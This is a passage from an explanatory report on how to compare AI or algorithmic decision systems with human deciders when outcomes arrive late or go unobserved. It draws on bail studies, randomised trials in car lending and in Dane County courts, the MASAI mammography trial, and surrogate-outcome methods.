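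They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the formula when they used their discretion. On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the formula's. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The 69% figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 41% to 97%. The abstract of the version in *The Review of Economic Studies* still reports that 90% did worse and 10% did better.

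Without random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could have learned almost nothing about the share of judges who did worse than the formula. When they used only the bounds that need no assumptions, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants, the share was at least 87%.

They conclude that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. The number of cases would still rise, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. Their decisions led to about 13.2 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, compared with 14.7 if everyone were released.

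#### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges seem to reflect skill as well as luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's predicted misconduct rate, based on the earlier half, was 1 point above the formula's, the judge's rate in the later half was on average 0.69 points above it. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify most of the good ones reliably.

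The better judges overruled the formula about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used information that the formula didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the formula's inputs, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. The better judges outperformed this model of their decisions, while the weaker ones did worse than it. Imputation would therefore be most misleading for the better judges, because they saw something useful that wasn't recorded.

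Weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

Angelova and colleagues examined eight characteristics of judges. Experience, politics and a law degree did not distinguish the better judges. The only clear result was that former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be among them. If none of the eight characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in three.

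The study also tested whether the judges had other aims. When each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the formula. About a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities than the formula, but those judges tended to be more accurate, so concern for fairness doesn't explain the others' poor results.

Studies like this usually assume that a strict judge jails everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus some others. That was clearly false here, since defendants released by judges with the same release rate had very different misconduct rates. Angelova and colleagues' method doesn't need the assumption, but it needs a reliable average relationship between release and misconduct across judges. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* examines how a weaker version, which only has to hold on average, can fail when judges have different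 preferences and prior beliefs, or interpret the same evidence differently. A bank would face this problem if its lenient loan officer was generous to salaried applicants but stricter than any other officer with builders.

### Hiring and medicine

The bail results have parallels in hiring and medicine. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who often overruled a recommendation made worse hires. They also cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from guidelines. But other researchers found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, possibly because they know more, so an individual override may be right even if most are mistakes.

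Some medical settings have no comparable patients with known outcomes. If doctors stop treating a patient because they expect no neurological recovery, and the patient dies, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that reweighting and imputation are hard to justify in such cases. Whether the outcome becomes visible depends on the same prognosis that the model is supposed to help with, and perhaps on things the doctors noticed at the bedside but didn't record.

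The paper therefore divides patients into certain and uncertain cases. It scores the model in the usual way on the certain cases, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened in the uncertain ones. A bank could ask experienced lenders to estimate how many of the 1,000 missing applicants would have repaid. This is better than leaving those applicants out, but like any expert review, it measures the AI system against human opinion.

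### Who has to choose first

Suppose the bank had only one officer and an unlimited number of past decisions. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an observer could ever tell which of two parties knows more if one decides and the other only advises. The observer sees both parties' choices but only the results of the decider's. The paper assumes that one party knows everything the other knows and more. Real lending is more complicated because the officer and the AI system may each know something the other doesn't.

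Babichenko considers tests that score each round and pick the winner by average score. The decider and the adviser both know about the test and care only about winning it. If they choose at the same time, some such test can identify which of them is better informed. When the decision is whether to accept or reject a risky project, as in lending, a test can also work if the adviser goes first. But no such test works if the decider goes first and the adviser responds. A bank that wants to keep this kind of comparison possible should therefore record the AI system's recommendation before the system can see what the officer chose.

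Testing people in this way may lead a decider who wants to win to stop making the best choices. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random already achieves half.

If both parties make the best choice they can, no record, however long, can show whether following the adviser would have led to better results. Babichenko's model has only one decider, so it lacks the differences between lenient and strict judges that made the bail comparisons possible.

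## Running a randomised comparison and waiting for the result

The bank can't find out whether the applicants its officer refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them, and it can choose those applicants at random. A coin toss is unrelated to an applicant's risk, so the groups it creates are alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

### What the bank could randomise

The bank could send each application at random to either the officer or the AI system, which measures the whole effect of handing over the job. Or the officer could decide every case but see the AI system's recommendation in a random half of them. This shows whether the advice helps the officer, not whether the AI system decides better, because an officer who ignores good advice will do no better with it. A bank that already relies on a machine could randomise the human's involvement. Costello, Down and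 Mehta used a field experiment with 428 lenders to study human discretion alongside a machine's credit model. Human discretion improved somewhat on the machine's recommendations, according to a summary by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams.

The bank could also have the officer and the AI system decide every application separately, and toss a coin to choose between their decisions only when they disagree. This takes far fewer loans. Suppose 15% of the applicants whom only the AI system approves would default, compared with 20% of those whom only the human approves. The AI system's overall default rate would then be 550 in 6,000, or 9.2%, against the human's 10%. A trial that randomised every application would need about 19,600 approved loans in each group to detect that difference with a 5% significance level and 80% power. Five out of six of those loans would go to applicants whom both approve, so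 they wouldn't help to distinguish the two. Comparing 15% with 20% directly takes only about 900 loans to applicants whom only the AI system approves, and about 900 to those whom only the human approves.

| Design | Loans needed | Applications needed |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the decider | 19,600 in each arm | 65,300 |
| Toss a coin when the deciders disagree | 900 in each disagreement group | 18,000 |
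| Lend to everyone whom either decider approves | 900 in each disagreement group | 9,000 |

Deciding the disagreement cases by coin toss takes twice as many applications as lending to everyone in those cases, because the bank turns half of those applicants away. Lending to all of them is faster but riskier. If 25% of the applicants approved only by the AI system defaulted, the bank would lose an average of 250 on each of their loans, or 225,000 on 900 loans.

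Randomising only the disagreement cases is also easier to defend to applicants, because nobody gets a decision that both deciders thought was wrong. But both have to decide every case without seeing the other's choice, and the design doesn't test an officer who has AI advice. None of the designs shortens the wait, since the last results arrive five years after the last loan.

### A car lender that randomised the decider

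*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed a trial at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. The lender launched an automated underwriting system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to about 141,000 loans.

The machine's loans were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Their profit rate was 2.7 points higher than the 26.4% on the humans' loans. The machine also charged 0.44 points more interest, so picking better borrowers may explain only part of the extra profit. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that humans and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on risky and complex ones.

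These figures cover only the loans that were made. A decider that makes a few very safe loans can earn more per loan but less overall, so a bank should also compare profit per application. Randomisation makes that comparison fair because both deciders receive similar applicants, and the bank doesn't need to know whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

The human underwriters' incentives may explain part of the gap. They were competing with other lenders for business, and their employer restricted loans above 125% of the car's value when the borrower was risky. They approved unusually risky borrowers just below that limit, and the machine's advantage was especially large there. Better incentives might have closed some of the gap without automation.

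The loans near the limit also show why the lender had to wait. The machine's extra advantage on loans just below the limit was 0.4 points after 12 months, which could easily have been chance, but it grew to 4.3 points after 24 months and 8.0 points after 36. Even in 2021, the data covered the full life of only 18,899 loans. The machine's default rate on those was 1.7 points lower, close to the result for the whole sample. Jansen and colleagues used a statistical model to predict defaults on loans that were still running, so the overall profit figure probably depends partly on predictions.

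### Randomising the advice in Dane County

A court may have to leave the final decision to a judge, but it can still randomise what the judge sees. The Dane County trial did this with a scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. One judge heard all of them and saw the formula's scores and recommendation in 948 cases chosen at random.

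The judge can make two kinds of error. One is to release someone who then commits a crime, which the records show. The other is to demand cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, which nobody can observe. Even so, the trial can show whether the advice changed the total number of errors. Suppose each arm had 1,000 hearings, with these invented results:

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
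|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 180 | 172 |
| Released, no new arrest | 570 | 568 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Let h be the number of people in each arm who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows h, but random assignment makes it about the same in both arms. Without advice, the judge released 570 of these people, so the judge must have demanded cash unnecessarily from the other h − 570. The total errors are:

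- Judge alone: 180 + (h − 570) = h − 390
- Judge with advice: 172 + (h − 568) = h − 396

h could be between 570 and 820, so the judge's error rate without the advice could be between 18% and 43%. But the advice prevents 6 errors per 1,000 hearings whatever h is, because h cancels out when we subtract one total from the other.

The same calculation works when one error is worse than the other. If an unnecessary demand for cash is w times as bad as releasing someone who offends, the advice changes the total loss by 2w − 8, so it reduces the loss when w is below 4.

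This method assumes that showing the judge the advice affects the arrestee only through the judge's decision. That would be false if the judge told arrestees their scores and this changed their behaviour. The method also assumes that advice in one hearing doesn't affect the next, which is why Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests. It scores each decision by what the arrestee would have done if released without payment, and doesn't account for whether cash bail would have changed that.

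#### Why the formula alone gets only bounds

The judge made the final decision in every hearing, whatever the formula recommended. The records show what happened after a judge released someone despite a recommendation for cash bail, but not what happened after a judge required cash bail despite a recommendation for release.

Of the 943 hearings without advice, 89 were of that second kind. If all 89 people would not have offended, the judge made 89 errors that the formula would have avoided. If all of them would have offended, the formula would have made 89 errors that the judge avoided. The difference between the two error rates could therefore vary by 2 × 89 / 943, or about 19 percentage points.

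The hearings with advice narrow this range. In those, the judge demanded cash against the formula's recommendation only 70 times in 948. Because the two arms contain similar people, the extra releases give more evidence about the behaviour of people the formula would release. The range is then about 15 points at most, and it would stay at about 15 points with a million hearings if the judge and the formula disagreed equally often.

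#### What the trial found

Seeing the advice made the judge agree with the formula 5.6 percentage points more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's overall error rate or in either kind of error. The formula was harsher than the judge but generally not significantly better at avoiding releases that ended badly.

Whether the judge was better overall depends on the loss ratio, which in this study is how bad an unnecessary demand for cash is relative to a release that ends badly. This is the reverse of the lender's ratio, which compares a default with a wrongful refusal. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives thresholds for missed court dates and violent crime, and the published paper gives one for any new crime.

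| Outcome to avoid | Ratio from which the judge alone is preferred |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 |
| Any new crime | 1.78 |
| New violent crime | 0.35 |

Below these thresholds, the data don't show which is better. The formula was never clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. At a ratio of 1, the overall result is clear only for violent crime. Just 5% of the people in the study were accused of a new violent crime, so by that standard cash bail was unnecessary in nearly all the extra cases where the formula called for it. The published abstract says that replacing the judge with an algorithm makes classification worse, but for the other two outcomes this depends on how much weight unnecessary bail gets.

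Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They gave it the facts the formula uses, told it to act as a Dane County judge, and described the risks of jailing people unnecessarily and of releasing them. It recommended cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge, and it was not significantly better at avoiding bad releases. Llama 3 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models. But the data are public, so researchers can run a newer model on the same cases without another trial. The bounds will be narrow if the new model rarely recommends releasing people from whom the judge demanded cash.

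#### The final report

The published paper came out in September 2025 but still uses interim data, covering around 40% of the trial's cases. It presents the results as an illustration of its method, not as the trial's final findings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) had already summarised the whole trial, which randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed people for two more years.

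The advice changed decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released without payment when the judicial officer saw the scores, compared with 58% when the officer did not. But new crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the advice and 27% without it. The researchers also found no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, time in jail or racial fairness.

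Griffin and colleagues conclude that the formula "simply had no effect", which is a little too strong. If the interim data were 40% of the total, the trial had roughly 4,700 cases. With a sample of that size, the true effect of the advice could plausibly be anywhere from a 1.5 percentage point reduction to a 3.5 point increase in the share of cases with a new crime.

They suggest that the formula was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and that bail itself may have done little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would behave differently depending on the bail decision. Suppose advice changed 13% of all decisions, and 5% of the people affected committed one crime fewer as a result. The crime rate would fall by only 0.65 percentage points, and detecting that fall from 27% would take about 73,000 hearings in each arm. A trial that measures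 only crime can therefore miss an improvement in how well a judge identifies who is dangerous.

These results don't necessarily contradict the New York bail study, in which an algorithm appeared to do better than judges. That study compared a locally trained model with judges at the same jailing rate, so it tested how well the model ranked defendants. The Dane County formula had its own, harsher cut-off, and a formula can rank people well but still make many errors if its cut-off is in the wrong place. The New York study also estimated what jailed defendants would have done, whereas the Dane County analysis left those outcomes unknown and reported bounds.

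The county expanded its use of the assessment without waiting for the trial's result. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that courts would receive the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020. The Access to Justice Lab (2018), the Harvard group running the trial, had planned to deliver its final report in April 2022. The summary is dated January 2024, four years after the county's change.

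### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial shows that a trial can produce encouraging results early and still take years to answer its main question. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, the AI arm had 53,043 women and the other arm had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

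In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI arm, an AI system scored each one for cancer risk on a scale from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI system also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working in pairs without it. The AI system didn't decide alone in either arm, so the trial can't show whether it is better than a radiologist.

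In the early results, the AI arm found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% less reading work and no increase in false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. That headline is misleading, because interval cancers are the ones that screening did not find. They appear between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer interval cancers will appear later, so the researchers had to wait to count them.

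#### No worse, but not proven better

The AI arm had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (about 82 in total), and the standard arm had 1.76 (about 93). The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new method was not much worse than the old one. The protocol set the limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers. The top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the AI arm passed narrowly. The result is useful because AI that saves radiologists a lot of work doesn't have to find more cancers to be worth using.

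The MASAI result does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because its confidence interval also includes no change and an increase. AusDoc nevertheless reported in its headline that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%". Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also credits AI with a 12% reduction. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each arm, roughly eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

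Other results also favoured AI. The AI arm had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both arms.

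The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence than it seems that screening with AI missed fewer cancers. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI arm and 262 in the standard arm. If 93 interval cancers had later appeared in each arm, sensitivity in the AI arm would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or about 78%. Most of the increase therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those might never have made the women ill.

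MASAI has not reported whether fewer women die of breast cancer. It also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, as Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's report. Other hospitals might get different results.

#### How much worse would a bank accept?

A bank could run a similar test if its AI system were cheaper than its officer. Suppose the true default rate is 10% under both, and the bank would accept a rate up to one percentage point higher with the AI system. It would need about 14,100 loans in each arm for an 80% chance of showing that the AI system is within that limit. With a limit of two points, it would need only about 3,500, so the bank may be tempted to set a high limit.

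It is better to choose the limit based on the money at stake. If the bank makes 6,000 loans from 10,000 applications, an extra percentage point of defaults means 60 more defaults. Each costs the bank 5,000, because it loses 4,000 instead of earning 1,000. To make up for that, the AI system would have to save more than 300,000, or 30 per application. The bank should set the limit before it sees any results.

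A badly run trial can also make an AI system look no worse than human staff. If staff in the AI arm ignored the system and decided as usual, both arms would have similar results and the system would probably pass. The bank should therefore check that decisions differed between the two arms.

### Borrowers who disappear before the end

MASAI excluded very few women, but a five-year lending trial will probably lose track of more people. Suppose the bank makes 900 loans in each disagreement group, sells 90 from each to another lender and never learns whether those were repaid. Among the remaining 810, there are 122 defaults in the AI system's group and 162 in the human's, or 15% and 20%. If all the missing loans in the AI system's group defaulted and none in the human's did, the true rates would be 24% and 18%. This worst case is unlikely, but in it, losing one loan in ten reverses the result.

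Losing cases during the wait matters most when the loss is related to the decision. A borrower whose finances improve may refinance elsewhere, while one in trouble stays. If the AI system charges more interest, its best borrowers have more reason to leave. About 55% of the car loans that Jansen and colleagues could follow for their full term were repaid early, but the rate hardly differed between the machine's loans and the humans'. The lender can count early repayment as a known outcome, along with the interest it lost.

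The bank should also count every application in the arm to which it was randomly assigned. If officers take over the AI system's hardest cases and the bank counts those as human decisions, the AI system is left with the easy cases and looks better than it is.

Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the bank tests for a difference once a year and stops as soon as one is significant at the 5% level, that chance is about 14% over five checks. The bank can avoid this by testing only at the end, or by requiring stronger evidence at each earlier check.

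### Deciders who change during the trial

The way people use advice can change as they get used to it. An officer may start out sceptical of the AI system and learn when to trust it, or start out careful and end up approving whatever it recommends. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

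The problem is worst when a trial randomises individual cases, as in Dane County. The same judge sees the advice in one hearing and not in the next, so lessons from the first can carry over. If the advice teaches an officer to read accounts better, the officer's unassisted decisions will improve too, and the trial will underestimate the benefit. Officers who see advice in only half of their cases may also come to depend on it less than those who see it every day. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no sign that advice in one hearing affected later ones, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

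They separate four effects by comparing how officers do on the same day after different histories:

| Effect | Officers in one group | Officers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | See advice for the first time today | Have never seen it |
| Habituation | Have always seen advice | See it for the first time today |
| Global | Have always seen advice | Have never seen it |
| Skilling | Always saw advice until today, when it was removed | Have never seen it |

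The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose advice reduces an officer's error rate by 3 points at first, but after a year of use the officer has stopped reading the files, which adds 5 points. The advice then makes the officer 2 points worse overall, although a trial of first-time users would have shown an improvement. In that case the bank might keep the system and retrain its officers. A harmful skilling effect would be a warning that officers could no longer do the job well if the system failed.

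Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four with a design that randomises officers instead of cases. Some officers always get advice, some never do, some start getting it at different times, and the rest begin with it and lose it at different times. With five periods, this takes at least ten officers, one for each schedule, and in practice more.

This reduces precision. Suppose 20 officers each make 500 loans, and any two loans by the same officer have a correlation of 0.01. The 10,000 loans then provide as much information as about 1,670 independent ones. A bank with few officers may do better to give half of them advice throughout and compare the two halves. That comparison measures only the global effect, but it uses every officer to do so.

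### When the system changes before the result arrives

Wang and Baiocchi's design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. A simple formula like the Public Safety Assessment can go unchanged for years, but a bank is unlikely to keep the same version of a language model for five. The car lender launched its system in 2013, and Jansen and colleagues presented their results in 2021. MASAI screened its first women in 2021 and reported its main result in January 2026. By the time such results appear, a buyer may only be able to get a newer version than the one tested.

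The bank could keep using the version it tested. It would know how well that version performs, but it would give up any improvements. It could instead let the developer update the system during the trial, always comparing the current version with the officer. That would measure how well the bank does, on average over five years, by relying on this developer's updates. It wouldn't show how good the latest version is, and the average could hide a bad update.

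A new version may also make most of the same decisions as the old one. If the two agree on 9,500 of 10,000 applications, the trial's results still apply to those 9,500 decisions, and the bank needs new evidence only about the other 500. To make this comparison, the bank must store each application exactly as the tested version received it.

Testing each version only against the previous one is risky because small declines can compound. If each new version is allowed an error rate up to 20% higher than the last, three updates could raise the error rate by 73% (1.2³ = 1.73) even though each one passed. The bank can prevent this by comparing every version with the original human officer.

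The bank in the lending example could also collect results for testing future AI systems. The officer refuses 4,000 applicants. If the bank lent to a random 10% of them, each of those 400 loans would represent ten refused applicants. Five years later, the bank could test any AI system on these loans and the loans the officer approved, even a system built after the loans were made. The developers would have to keep the results out of the new system's training data.

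This is expensive and not very precise. About 300 of the 400 loans would go to people whom both the officer and the current AI system refused. If 40% of them defaulted, the bank would lose about 300,000. The other 100 would go to people whom only the AI system approved. If 15 of them defaulted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. The bank would have to repeat this with many more applications to tell a 15% default rate from a 20% one.

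## Using early indicators in place of the final outcome

A bank that starts a trial of five-year loans will know after one year which borrowers have missed a payment. If missed payments predict defaults well enough, the bank can compare its loan officer with its AI system four years before the loans end. Statisticians call an early measurement used in place of a late outcome a surrogate outcome. Cancer researchers often use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. The extra cancers that radiologists found at screening in the MASAI trial were a similar early measure.

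Suppose the bank lends to 900 applicants whom only the officer approved and 900 whom only the AI system approved. In the bank's old records, half of the borrowers who missed a payment in the first year went on to default, compared with 5% of the others. After a year, a third of the officer's group and a fifth of the AI system's group have missed a payment.

| | Only the human approved | Only the AI system approved |
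|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 300 | 180 |
| Paid on time | 600 | 720 |
| Predicted defaults among those who missed (50%) | 150 | 90 |
| Predicted defaults among those who paid (5%) | 30 | 36 |
| Predicted default rate | 20% | 14% |

On this evidence, the AI system chooses better. The early measure also needs a smaller sample of loans. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, the bank would need about 610 loans in each group to tell apart default rates of 20% and 14%, but only about 170 in each group to detect the difference in missed payments.

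However, the 5% comes from past borrowers. Suppose the AI system tends to pick people who pay at first and fail later, so that 15% of its on-time payers default. That makes 108 defaults among them instead of 36, and the true default rate in its group would then be 22%. The officer would have decided better, and the first year's payments would not have shown it. The AI system does better than the officer only if fewer than 12.5% of its on-time payers default, which is two and a half times the old rate. The bank can calculate that threshold on the day it makes the prediction and judge whether so large an increase is plausible.

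### Why correlation is not enough

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the classic condition for a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He wanted a test on the surrogate to be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the final outcome at all. For that, the surrogate has to capture the whole connection between the two. In practice, among people with the same surrogate history, the rate of the final outcome must not depend on which treatment they had. For the bank, this means

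P(default | payment record, AI system approved) = P(default | payment record, officer approved)

The condition fails if 15% of on-time payers in the AI system's group default but only 5% of those in the officer's group do. Missed payments would still be correlated with default in both groups. Even in the AI system's group, borrowers who missed a payment would be more than three times as likely to default as those who paid on time. Relying on a measure can therefore lead to choosing the wrong decider, even when the measure predicts the outcome well within each group.

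Medicine has a well-known case of this. Heart attack patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether those drugs saved lives. It randomised only patients whose early indicator, the extra beats, had already improved on a drug. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The organisers had already stopped both drugs in 1989 because of the deaths. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators didn't know why more patients died on the drugs.

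Chen, Geng and Jia showed in 2007 that such failures can occur even when the surrogate causes the final outcome, a problem they called the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that a treatment can make the outcome worse even if it improves the surrogate on average and the surrogate improves the outcome on average.

Suppose a bank moves the payment date for 1,000 borrowers to the start of the month. The new date suits salaried borrowers, but many self-employed borrowers are short of cash then. Borrowers who miss a payment are charged fees, which make default more likely.

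| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in on-time payers | +200 | −100 |
| Chance of default after a missed payment | 6% | 60% |
| Chance of default after paying on time | 5% | 20% |
| Change in defaults | −2 | +40 |

Paying on time lowers the risk of default for both kinds of borrower. The new date affects defaults only by changing who pays on time, and it produces 100 more on-time payers overall. Yet defaults rise by 38, because the borrowers it helped were at little risk anyway.

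Randomising who gets the new payment date would not remove the paradox, because it would not randomise who pays on time. On-time payers would still differ from other borrowers in ways that affect default. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) notes that the paradox can occur even under Lauritzen's strict criterion, which requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The bank could avoid the paradox here by recording who is self-employed and predicting defaults separately for self-employed and other borrowers.

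### The surrogate index

A single early measure usually misses part of what matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction of the final outcome. Write S for the early measures, X for the facts known before the decision and Y for the final outcome. The method has three steps:

1. In old data that include final outcomes, learn the average outcome for each combination of early measures and prior facts: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
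2. In the new experiment, use μ to predict each person's final outcome.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two groups.

The prediction μ is the surrogate index. In the lending example it has only two values, 0.50 for borrowers who missed a payment and 0.05 for the rest. A bank could also base the prediction on account balances, overdraft use and changes in income.

Combining measures helps when one of them is easy to change without changing the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online shop that judges adverts by clicks. Clicks predicted purchases when the adverts were informative, but a clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time visitors spend on the website would reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

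The method rests on three assumptions. The first is that the treatment in the new experiment is as good as random among people with the same recorded facts. The second is surrogacy, which is Prentice's condition. The third, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, is that the link between early measures and outcome is the same in the old data as in the new experiment. For the bank's two groups, the last two assumptions together require that borrowers with the same early record are as likely to default in either group as they were in the old loans. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't jointly test these assumptions using the data available when the prediction is made.

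Unseen causes can break surrogacy even when the treatment works entirely through the early measure. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example in symbols. Let T be 1 for people who get some help and 0 for the others, and let U be an unseen strength that has nothing to do with who gets the help. Suppose that

S = T + U and Y = S + U

Suppose the final outcome Y is the sum of an early indicator S and an unseen cause U. In old data where nobody got help, S equals U, so Y is always twice S. The help raises S by 1, so an analyst relying on the old data would predict that Y rises by 2. Y rises by only 1, because the help doesn't change U. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops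 a version of the method for cases with unseen causes.

#### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. An experiment in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and records cover both groups for 36 quarters, or nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

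The researchers then set aside the later results for Riverside. They estimated the link between early records and nine-year employment from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and used it to predict the effect in Riverside from the first few quarters. For comparison, they calculated the effect on employment in those quarters alone.

| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Effect predicted by the index (points) |
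|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, more than seven years before the end of the study, the index almost exactly matched the true effect. The early effect on its own was nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits faded. The index's standard error was also 35% smaller than the full experiment's, because the index leaves out variation in the outcome that the early measures can't explain.

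The test is somewhat easier than the bank's problem because the final outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the first six. The bank's outcome, default after five years, doesn't include its early indicators in this way. Someone using the index in the 1980s also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough, and after three the index would have underestimated the effect by a third.

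With the full data, Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed in the first three quarters but looked reasonable after six. Comparability failed, because among people with the same first six quarters and background, average employment was a statistically significant 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere. An error like this does little harm if it is the same for everyone, because it cancels when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. The bank's error may not cancel, since an AI system that attracts late defaulters creates an error only in its own group.

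Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would have been compatible with effects from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without the comparability assumption, the range would have been from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. Almost all of the index's precision therefore came from the assumptions. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies, which would give later users more reason to trust those surrogates.

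### How often early verdicts turn out right

Online platforms have the largest collection of comparisons between early and late results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 experiments at Netflix with 1,098 test groups. They predicted effects at day 63 from the first 14 days of data and compared the conclusions with those from the actual results. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time. But using the predictions, Netflix would have launched only between 65% and 79% of the changes it would have launched using the actual 63-day results.

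High agreement is easy to reach when most changes make no clear difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes deserve a launch. A surrogate that finds 65 of them and wrongly approves 15 others agrees with the final results 95% of the time. A rule that rejected every change would agree 90% of the time. The bank should therefore measure what share of the real improvements a surrogate finds, as well as how often it agrees overall.

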